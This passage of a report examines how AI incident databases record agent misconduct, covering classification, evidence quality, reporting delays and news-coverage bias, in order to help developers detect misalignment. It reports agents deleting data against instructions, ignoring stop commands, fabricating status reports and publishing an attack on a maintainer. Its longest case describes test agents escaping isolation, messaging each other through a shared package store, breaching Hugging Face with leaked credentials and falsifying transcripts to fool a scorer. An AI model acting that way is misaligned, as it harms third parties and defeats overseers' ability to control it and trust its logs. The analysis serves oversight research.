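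Atherton distinguished delegated work that goes wrong from deliberate abuse of AI. This distinction excludes most misuse, but it doesn't separate misalignment from error. In one cyber case, an offensive agent made by CodeWall gained unauthorised access to McKinsey's AI platform. The access is called unauthorised because McKinsey hadn't agreed to it, not because the agent had defied CodeWall.

The seven workflow failures divide roughly as follows:

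- **Probably errors:** Google Antigravity wiped a user's D: drive while trying to clear a cache (1433), Claude Cowork deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop (1441), and Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club (1424). None of the summaries mentions an instruction that the agent ignored.
- **Too little information:** Amazon's coding tool Kiro was "reportedly implicated" in a 13-hour outage of a cloud service (1442), which leaves its part in the failure unclear.
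- **An evident limit, perhaps misunderstood:** An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a live database while working on a test system (1469), and the DisMech agent completed a task that its project had set aside for a newcomer to learn from (1470).
- **Possibly deliberate:** The agent "MJ Rathbun" published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code (1373).

Between one and three of the seven are therefore candidates for misalignment, or 0.9% to 2.8% of the batch. Although the DisMech case did little harm, the agent crossed a clear limit if it could see that the task was meant for a person. The loss of 15 years of photos was a greater harm but may have involved no disobedience.

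### The matplotlib case under each scheme

The attack on the volunteer is the hardest of the seven to classify. It began when an agent used a GitHub account to propose a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The agent was responding to a task marked "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because contributions had to come from people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh disputed some of its claims.

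The classification depends mostly on whether the person running the agent asked for the post. The table applies each scheme's definitions to both possibilities, except for the score of 8, which the Observatory itself assigned.

| Scheme | If the agent decided to attack him | If the operator asked for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, early version | Specification failure, accident | Deliberate or expected |
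| CSET, later version | AI harm, if damage to his reputation counts | The same |
| GMF | A "potential" technical failure | Outside its scope |
| MIT, cause | AI, intentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT, risk | 7.1, own goals | 4.3, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Loss of Control Risk Schema | Indication of manipulation | Misuse, so no indication |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 8 out of 9 | 1 out of 9 |
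| Misalignment-type event | Yes | No |

An event in which the agent acted alone is an "accident" in CSET's early version and "intentional" in MIT's. CSET's annotators considered whether the people responsible had expected the behaviour, while MIT's label depends on whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal. A developer that added together the "intentional" incidents from both would be combining counts based on different definitions.

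MIT's label for intent is also the same in both columns, so it can't help decide the case. CSET's later version can't either, because Shambaugh suffered the same harm whoever had the idea. The label for the main cause differs between the columns, but a classifier could choose it only if the reports showed what the operator had asked for.

The AIID lists SOUL.md, a file where OpenClaw users can describe an agent's character, among the systems involved. A third possibility is that the operator used this file to tell the agent to be combative but never mentioned Shambaugh. The post would then be neither directly ordered nor wholly the agent's own idea, and a developer might focus on how literally its model follows such descriptions.

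In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's summary of the *MJ Rathbun* incident still described the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. But one of the six reports attached to the incident, from Shambaugh's own blog, has "The Operator Came Forward" in its title. Anyone classifying this event should start with that report, because the summary appears to be out of date on the most important fact.

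Even METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database of agent misconduct, doesn't include this case, because all 24 of its public incidents come from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Misunderstanding or disobedience

Incident 1469 raises a different difficulty, because the outcome could have happened without anyone wanting it. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where engineers can test changes safely, but it deleted PocketOS's production database, which real customers depended on.

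The agent may have mistaken production for staging, or it may have known the difference and deleted the database because that was the quickest way to finish its task. Either way, it must have had access to the live system. That would make the owner's setup partly responsible, but it wouldn't explain the agent's choice.

The deletion alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both of them predict it. What helps is evidence that would be much more likely under one than the other. In terms of odds,

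odds of disobedience after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agent disobeyed ÷ chance of the evidence if it misunderstood)

Suppose, for illustration, that one such deletion in ten is disobedience, so the odds of disobedience start at 1 to 9. In the log, the agent called the database "production" just before deleting it. If this would happen in 80% of cases of disobedience and 10% of misunderstandings, the odds rise eightfold to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. Now suppose the agent also left the deletion out of its account of the work, and that this is ten times as likely after disobedience as after a misunderstanding. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises to about 90%.

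The size of the loss is much weaker evidence of misalignment. In the DataTalks.Club case, Claude Code deleted the snapshots as well as the database. But it was using Terraform, which can remove a whole set of cloud resources with one command, so a single mistake could have deleted both without any intent to prevent recovery.

Explicit instructions make it much easier to distinguish misalignment from misunderstanding. In the Replit case, the user had reportedly told the agent repeatedly not to make changes, so a misunderstanding is less plausible than at PocketOS, where the limit may only have been implied by the task. Even when an instruction was explicit, a developer should check that it was still in the model's context.

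A developer with the full session can also rerun it with the production database clearly marked and everything else unchanged. If the agent then usually leaves the database alone, the original deletion was probably a misunderstanding. If it keeps deleting the database, disobedience becomes a more likely explanation. The developer would need many runs because a model can act differently each time. The model might also behave better if it recognised the replay as a test.

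Developers don't always have to establish the agent's motive before applying a trigger. The example rule for a coding agent applies whenever the agent deletes data after the customer has told it not to, and the cause matters only when the developer decides how to restore the agent's permissions. The rule would cover the Replit deletion if the developer could confirm that the customer gave those instructions. It would cover the PocketOS deletion only if someone had explicitly put the production database off limits.

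## Checking an event: evidence and delay

Before acting on a database entry, a developer has to judge the evidence behind it. The developer also has to establish when the event happened and who knew about it, because the trigger's time limit may already have started.

### Five grades of evidence

The table ranks evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how much it can show about what a model did.

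| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Someone alleges that a product misbehaved, which gives the developer something to search for | The person may have invented or exaggerated the event, or left out their own instructions |
| Screenshot | The words on one screen | Anyone can edit or crop it, and it may start after the user goaded the model |
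| Shared chat link | The conversation as the chatbot company stored it | It may not show the user's settings or earlier chats, and it can't prove that the model did what it claimed |
| Developer's statement | The model, its settings and the developer's acceptance that the event happened | The company chooses what to look for and what to publish |
| Full logs read by outsiders | Instructions, actions and reports in order, across every session involved | Logs can have gaps or false entries, and may be too long for anyone to read |

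A developer's admission is strong evidence that something happened, because companies have little reason to confess to misconduct that didn't occur. It is weaker evidence of how far the misconduct went. Which source is best also depends on the question. A shared link to a chat is better evidence of its exact words than a company's paraphrase, and the victim's own records are usually the best evidence of harm.

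The number of reports attached to a record is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists four reports for each of two incidents in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a founder's files and an engineer's production database. It lists one report for an incident in which Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files. Four articles can all repeat one user's post, so a developer should trace each one to its original source.

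### The breach of Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach is the best case for comparing these kinds of evidence, because outsiders eventually read the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

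The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Agents also got onto the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they used these credentials between 11 and 13 July to get into Hugging Face's live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

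Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model drove the agent or who operated it, according to ElcomSoft, a maker of forensic software. Its logs were detailed enough for it to reconstruct roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, as the Institute for Security and Technology reports, but they did not show whose agent it was.

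OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating a separate alert. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. This evidence is stronger than either company's account alone because the two companies' records agreed on details that neither had published.

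### The public records beside the August reports

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and three outside researchers published theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

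Neither report is among the twelve attached to Incident 1604, the AI Incident Database's record of the breach. AIM has at least seven entries about the breach, dated from 21 July to 6 September, so it includes more of the later news but spreads it across separate entries.

| Question | AIID's record | AIM's entries | August reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models acted? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model | Varies by entry | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
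| How many agents? | No figure in the editor's text | From one agent to "thousands" | About 1,200 communicated and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they attack? | No motive, though they allegedly "accessed test solutions" | To cheat on a test | Mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they alter evidence? | Not covered | Not covered in the summaries | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts |
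| What had OpenAI noticed earlier? | Not covered in the editor's text | One entry says the breach went undetected for days | Warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |

The number of agents varies most between accounts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) each describe a single agent. By September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) described "thousands" of agents attacking Hugging Face and taking over a German programming site. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reported thousands of agents on the message board, although the investigation it covered had counted about 1,200. A developer that needs a number should take it from the original report.

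Later coverage also blurred the timing. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as coordinating "for months". OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, but the first agents to do so were working on unrelated training tasks, such as looking for a missing protein file. OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, which wiped the old messages, and the agents behind the breach started a new message board two days later. A reader of the AIM entry could easily think that one group had been planning the attack since spring.

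### What only the logs revealed

The investigators worked from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They divided up work, assigned tasks and passed on notes when their runs were about to end.

According to the logs, 533 agents had also been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. That rate is alarming, but it covers only agents that had already broken out of their isolation by using the board. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in total. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. The higher figure is useful to a developer that wants to know how agents behave once they can talk to each other, and the lower one to a developer estimating how often a test like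 this will go wrong.

The logs also clearly show misalignment rather than misunderstanding. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on. At least one refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

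Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the software that marks the test, although early accounts said they were looking for the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the marking worked.

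The agents broke into another company largely to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. They could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs or from news reports.

The remedy depends on why the agents cheated. If they cheated only to get answers, keeping answers off the internet might have been enough. If impossible tasks and the prospect of a check drove them to cheat, the developer also has to look for impossible tasks in its other tests.

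### How far to trust written reasoning

The evidence for this motive comes largely from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a task. A trace may not reflect why the model acted as it did, because the model can leave out a consideration that mattered or write a justification for something it would have done anyway.

The investigators had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, so at least 86 showed both. When made to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. The labels therefore support little more than the investigators' own tentative wording,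 "seemed primarily motivated".

The agents' behaviour gives the traces some support. Agents that can already generate every flag have little need to steal flags, and one of the main organisers apparently stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to the test's machinery. The agents also probably didn't write the traces to mislead. A search for agents that shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer found none, and many seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

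A less deliberate cause is still possible. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have joined mostly because other agents asked them to, whatever reasons they wrote down. Rerunning the model with the requests removed would test this, but the investigators couldn't do so because OpenAI had locked away the research model after the breach.

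### Gaps and false entries in the logs

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. They learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a better forgery would have been harder to spot, so they can't rule out others. A log that an agent can alter is therefore weaker evidence for a developer than one it can't.

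Missing transcripts were a bigger problem at first. By the end of their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI provided a much fuller set for the third visit, and the investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified transcripts, which was one of the most important findings in their report.

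To test the fuller set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to their senders. With a sample that size, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%, which is still very good coverage of the agents involved. Some transcripts were incomplete, though, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators also couldn't read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. Its analyses often favoured the agents. One failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding label. A second analysis suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since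 the other agents had approved it. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but doubt that they would have noticed.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, imposed by law if companies won't grant it.

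The criticism is fair when it comes to causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned fixes would work. Neither question was in scope at OpenAI, though both matter because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access.

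*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. At OpenAI, the investigators had plenty of activity logs but could not run the main model or retrieve data directly from the company's systems.

Even this limited investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. METR thinks a full one could take weeks or months. A developer whose trigger has a three-day limit therefore has to act before the best evidence is available, and revise its response when the logs have been read.

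### How long events take to reach the AIID

Before an event appears in a database, the developer or someone else has to notice it, someone has to make it public, and an editor or a program has to enter it, and each step adds a delay.

The last delay is the easiest to measure. Atherton lists the date of each incident in the AIID's batch for May to July 2026, but not the date he created its ID. If he assigned the IDs in order, he created the record for Incident 1542, about Summer Yue's emails, after the one for Incident 1526, which concerns an event of 4 June. The email incident happened on 23 February and its record was created in June, so that would put the delay at between 101 and 127 days.

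The same method gives a delay of between 108 and 115 days for Incident 1613, in which Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a sandbox exploit. The record gives the incident date as 7 April. If that is the date of a document rather than the event, the true delay was longer.

The delay for Incident 1604 was much shorter, at 11 days. The breach was world news, while Yue's emails and the sandbox exploit attracted less attention, so the AIID may be quickest with the events that developers are most likely to hear about anyway.

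For the 11 incidents that Atherton grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the median delay was at least 34 days, and three took more than 100 days. A developer that checks only the AIID will usually learn of such an event after a three-day or even a 30-day limit has passed. AIM is much faster, but every database is limited to events that someone has disclosed.

### When the developer knew

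For several incidents in 2026, the longest delay came before anything was public.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the intrusion, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | From May | Around 26 May, in part | 5 August |
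| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | July | 30 July |
| An AI agent reportedly gets into a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme | June | Unclear | September |
| Google's Gemini reportedly carries out intrusions | May | Unclear | September |

Anthropic learned of the Claude incidents at most a few weeks before the public did. The earliest one took at least 91 days to become public, so for most of that time Anthropic hadn't noticed it. The Medicare case took at least two months to become public and the Gemini case at least three, but the dates alone don't show whether the companies in those two cases were slow to notice or slow to tell anyone.

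The breach is the only case in which the public knew of the event first. The intrusion was public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But OpenAI had seen much of what led up to it. Around 26 May, one of its teams observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

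On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted cyber tests two days later. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

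Suppose OpenAI had promised to pause a test within three days of learning that agents were evading their isolation. If the three days ran from the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If they ran from OpenAI's public statement, the deadline would have been 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. The starting date would therefore have determined whether the promise could prevent any harm. Whose knowledge counts also matters, because the staff on call knew things that the leaders did not.

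### Consequences for the three uses of public records

A developer that wants to learn about its own models' misconduct should follow victims' and users' reports without waiting for a database. OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It had no evident reason to suspect its own agents, although it had recently found some of them breaking out of a test. If it had searched its logs then, it might have found the connection before 19 July, when agents were spreading through OpenAI's own infrastructure. The AIID's record came too late to prompt that search, and it named OpenAI only because OpenAI had already come forward.

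Delay matters less when a developer wants to learn from a rival's incident, because the rival's failure is still informative weeks later. Anthropic searched its own test runs within weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure and found the three Claude incidents. The detail of the evidence matters more. A developer would learn from the AIID's summary to check its sandboxes. It would also learn from the investigators' report to look for impossible tasks, shared storage that agents could use to communicate, and transcripts that agents could alter. That report isn't attached to the AIID's record, so the developer has to search for it separately.

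Outsiders who want to check whether a developer kept its promise depend most on dates. Hugging Face's post of 16 July, a public record that OpenAI didn't control, proves that the intrusion had happened by then. But the dates that would show when OpenAI's duty began (late May, 27 June and 5 July) come from OpenAI's own report. Until OpenAI chose to publish them, a watchdog using public records could have concluded that the company responded within a day of learning about the problem.

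## How news coverage shapes what is recorded

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because the victim noticed it, disclosed it and was prominent enough for the disclosure to make world news. Few misalignment-type events are likely to meet all three conditions. This creates coverage bias, a difference between the events that happen and those that are recorded. Because of this bias, a serious event can go unrecorded, and the number of recorded events can rise or fall while the model's behaviour stays the same.

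### Five steps between an event and a record

In a database built on news, an event has to pass five steps, and misalignment-type events can drop out at every one.

Someone must notice an event before it can be recorded. An agent that deletes a database leaves obvious damage, but one that falsely reports a finished task leaves no visible sign until somebody checks. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the chatbot Grok told a user for months that edits to an online encyclopedia were waiting in a review queue that didn't exist, and gave ticket numbers and deadlines. Concealed misconduct is therefore the kind most likely to go unrecorded because nobody notices it.

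For the press to cover an incident, someone who noticed it must be able and willing to speak. Many agents work inside companies, where confidentiality rules can stop staff from sharing a transcript. A company whose agent has lost customers' data also has a reason to keep quiet.

Next, a journalist must find the event newsworthy. Summer Yue's deleted emails made a good story because her job at Meta is to keep AI systems under control. In another of the Observatory's cases, an agent also ignored repeated commands to stop. It was supposed to fetch a verification code, but it used the user's address to sign up for an email service and began obtaining an access key for itself. This is arguably worse than deleting emails because the agent was gaining new access, but none of the AIID's agent records from February to July 2026 describes the case.

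The database must then cover the outlet and its language. AIM takes its articles from what the OECD calls "reputable international news outlets", but the selection is uneven. Of the 15 articles in AIM's March entry on the Observatory's study, seven are from Greek websites and one is from Democratic Underground, an American discussion forum. The AIID depends more on where its editor looks. Atherton spent part of early 2026 searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the archive had missed. One incident he found, a scam video that used the footballer Luka Modrić, dated from 2023.

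Finally, an editor or a model must accept the event into the database, and either may reject an AI's disobedience if it harmed nobody, even if a newspaper covered it. AIM can also include research that doesn't describe an event in ordinary use. In OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), the model classified an article about a laboratory study as a hazard, while noting that the study was experimental and reported no actual harm.

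These losses multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people notice 40% of events and make 10% of those public, that journalists cover 5% of the public ones, that the database monitors the right outlet 80% of the time, and that it admits half of what it finds. The share of events that reach a record is then

*d* = 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0008

or one event in 1,250. A developer whose agent had caused 1,000 such events would still have a 45% chance of finding no record of any of them. And if a scandal made journalists three times as interested in disobedient agents, the number of records would triple without any change in the agents.

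### Deepfake scams and shares of coverage

Deepfake scams pass these steps much more easily. The victim has lost money and may go to the police, the celebrity whose face the scammers used wants to warn the public, and the reporter can put a famous name and a sum of money in the headline.

Scams of this kind were the largest group in both of the AIID's batches from February to July 2026, making up 22 of 109 new incident IDs in the first and 27 of 148 in the second. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents (77%) as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The Repository also reports that systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents. TIME found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, and that incidents involving deepfake video had overtaken those involving self-driving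 cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. All these figures describe the AIID's contents, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Actual fraud has probably grown too, because the tools are cheap and work in any language. But its growth in the archive distorts every other category's share of the records. The MIT researchers report that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. That proportion could fall even if the number of such failures rose. If they went from 40 of 100 records to 60 of 300, their share would halve from 40% to 20%. The falling proportion therefore does not by itself show that AI systems have become more reliable.

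The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the main study of how AIM's contents change over time. It sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some come and go, and some decline.

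*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks proportions, so a theme can decline even while its number of reports grows. This suits the paper's purpose of showing policymakers where public attention is moving, but a developer would learn less from it. The Hugging Face breach would fit naturally under cyberattacks, as would criminals' use of AI to write ransomware, so a rise in that theme could reflect either more capable criminals or more agents misbehaving. A theme whose coverage fluctuates is also a poor basis for a trigger, since a month with few reports may only mean that journalists were covering other subjects.

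Databases can influence the news in turn. Atherton notes that a February 2026 Guardian article picked up the AIID's analysis of deepfake fraud as a business model. Such coverage may prompt more people to report scams, which can then enter the archive. News about one incident can also create another. When Ars Technica covered the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, it published quotations attributed to the maintainer that AI had reportedly made up. The article was retracted and now has its own AIID number.

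### Kosovo in the AIID

Atherton warns that clusters in the AIID don't measure how often harm occurs, and the warning applies to companies as well as countries. This matters for a trigger because a developer would count incidents under its own name.

His search of Kosovo's press shows how large the effect can be. Fifteen incidents have titles that concern Kosovo, and six of them happened in 2025. Fourteen of the 15 are in his group for political influence operations, which has 25 IDs. So more than half of that group comes from one country of under two million people, largely because he chose to search its press.

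This search improved the archive by adding incidents that had received little or no attention abroad and would otherwise have stayed hard to find. But a plot of political incidents by the date their IDs were assigned would show a surge in the summer of 2026 that was due in large part to what the editor was reading.

The cut-off between batches also affects counts. Atherton says that several notable developments in agentic AI happened, or received more coverage, near the end of July, but that he processed them too late for the summer batch, so they will appear in the autumn figures. A rule that compared one batch with the next would therefore undercount agent incidents in summer and overcount them in autumn.

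### Countries, politics and framing

News coverage of AI risks also differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage from January 2022 to October 2024 in English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify 36,793 negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles and sort them into the seven domains of MIT's risk taxonomy. The model's sorting scored 0.90 out of 1 on a sample of 300 that the researchers had labelled by hand.

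Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use ranged from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The domain that includes misalignment, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", was not among the leading domains in any country. It appeared most often in Israeli and US articles, at 21.4% and 20.0%. The same failure might therefore be more likely to get coverage in one country than in another, although the study doesn't test this directly. It counts the risks that articles discuss, including predicted ones, and many of the articles may not describe an incident.

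Allaham and colleagues compared 69 US outlets by political leaning. Left-leaning outlets tended to present safety risks as a lack of capability or robustness, for example by describing a chatbot's guardrails as crude and easily broken. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including human extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. The researchers give examples of this contrast but don't measure it, and outlets they classed as "right" supplied only 5.8% of the American articles. Still, the contrast suggests that if an agent deleted files against orders, one newspaper might describe a faulty product and another an AI out of control. AIM's models work only from the articles, so the mix of newspapers can affect the label.

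The study itself has a coverage bias, because its results describe only news that anyone can read for free. The researchers could retrieve just 17.5% of the articles on their filtered list. The rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents that affected American workers and ran into similar problems. AIM had 600 such incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, supported by 6,744 news reports and concentrated in the arts and entertainment. Ledford points out that the press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily, regardless of how exposed that industry actually was to AI. Warehouse workers and call-centre staff had no celebrities to draw similar coverage.

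Ledford found that reports in the AIID often framed the same incident differently, and that a single article could provide grounds for treating an incident as a labour issue. Misalignment-type events are just as sensitive to framing. If ten reporters describe an AI system deleting a database and only one mentions that the owner had forbidden it, the case for disobedience depends on that one article.

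### How many Observatory incidents the AIID contains

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report as a main finding that the AIID, which draws on news coverage, "captured only a small fraction" of the incidents they identified. But their paper doesn't give a count, list the matches or describe how they made the comparison, so the fraction could be 1% or 15%.

A rough check supports them. Their table of examples describes 26 separate incidents, and only two of these, Yue's emails and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, clearly match the agent incidents that the AIID added from February to July 2026. The AIID's groups for agents, cybersecurity and chatbots contain 43 new IDs from those six months. Even if every one matched a different Observatory incident, they would cover only 43 of 698, or about 6%. IDs from before February could add some more, since the Observatory's data start in October 2025.

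The overlap is much larger for incidents that did serious damage. The paper describes five of these in detail, and three appear to have AIID numbers from the same six months: Claude Code's deletion of a course platform's infrastructure, Google Antigravity's deletion of a whole drive, and the Amazon outage that involved the coding tool Kiro. The overlap is similarly large for incidents that drew the most attention on X. At least four of the five agent incidents with the most posts in the Observatory's data are in the AIID.

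Most of the Observatory's incidents attracted no such attention. Nine incidents account for 161 of its 895 credible reports, which leaves 734 reports for the other 689 incidents. So at least 644 incidents (92% of the total) rest on a single post. For one of these to be covered in the news, a journalist would have had to come across that post, understand it and think it worth a story.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the gap to features that make the incidents less newsworthy, but some of it comes from the AIID's admission rules. In one of the Observatory's examples, Claude removed explicit content from a user's configuration file without telling the user. An AIID editor would probably have rejected that event however widely it was reported, because it caused no evident harm. The researchers could separate the two causes by comparing only incidents that required someone to repair damage,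 since Claude already rated the harm in every post.

The date of the comparison also matters. The AIID had no record of Yue's emails until June, so a search of it in March, when newspapers covered the Observatory's study, would have missed the most widely discussed incident in the dataset.

### Who posts on X

The Observatory does not rely on journalists but depends on another narrow group, people who post on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people on X tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Such people use coding agents, recognize a command log and enjoy showing colleagues something strange. Their posts therefore over-represent coding and other professional uses, and under-represent consumer chatbots and the use of AI in healthcare, education and government.

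The search terms narrow the group further because they are all in English, apart from a set of emojis. A programmer who complains in Portuguese that Claude deleted her files may turn up only if she adds one of those emojis, such as a skull or a shocked face. Posts must also include a picture or a link, which people rarely attach when describing something that happened at work under a confidentiality agreement.

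The AIID's and the Observatory's biases partly complement each other. There is a fair chance that a harmless but revealing breach by a coding agent will reach the Observatory, and that a chatbot conversation that ends in tragedy will reach the AIID through a lawsuit. Both will probably miss a hospital's scheduling agent that quietly overrides a nurse's instruction. The nurse may take it for a glitch, the hospital may not allow her to post a screenshot, and no journalist will hear of it unless a patient is hurt.

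The amount of news coverage a product's failures tend to get affects what its developer can infer from a lack of recorded incidents. Several months without a record is weak evidence that a popular coding agent rarely misbehaves in serious ways, but it is almost no evidence of this for agents sold to hospitals or banks.

### The penalty on openness

Companies also influence the record by deciding what to publish about their own models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue, has 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them: 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and one from the card for Opus 4.6. The other three came from one OpenAI blog post, and none came from Google, Meta or xAI.

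METR needs a detailed account of each incident, so a company that writes three paragraphs about each case gets an entry for each, while a company that reports only an overall rate of misconduct, or nothing at all, gets none. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's never do. The difference between 13 incidents for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6 could likewise come from a more thorough system card or a less obedient model.

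A trigger that counted incidents disclosed by developers would penalize the companies that disclose most. Suppose company A's agents cause 10 serious events in a year and it publishes 8, while company B's cause 50 and it publishes 5. A rule that restricts any developer with more than 6 public incidents would restrict A but not B, although B had five times as many events. A's managers would soon see that they could avoid the restriction by publishing shorter system cards. If they did, the public would lose evidence about A's models as well.

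The penalty is weaker for incidents that outsiders discover, because the developer can't prevent those by writing less. Openness still affects them, because misconduct is easier to notice and photograph when a company shows users its agent's full command log than when it shows a positive summary of the finished task. Some companies will share more if nobody can link the incident to them. Anonymous entries, such as the two in METR's catalogue, help readers learn what can go wrong, but they don't identify the developer that has to act.

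### What correction is possible

Ecologists and epidemiologists often face incomplete lists, and they have a method called capture-recapture for estimating what the lists miss. Suppose a news database contains *n*₁ events and a tracker of social media posts contains *n*₂, with *m* events on both lists. If the lists are independent, the share of the tracker's events that also appear in the news database should equal the share of all events that do. The estimated total is therefore

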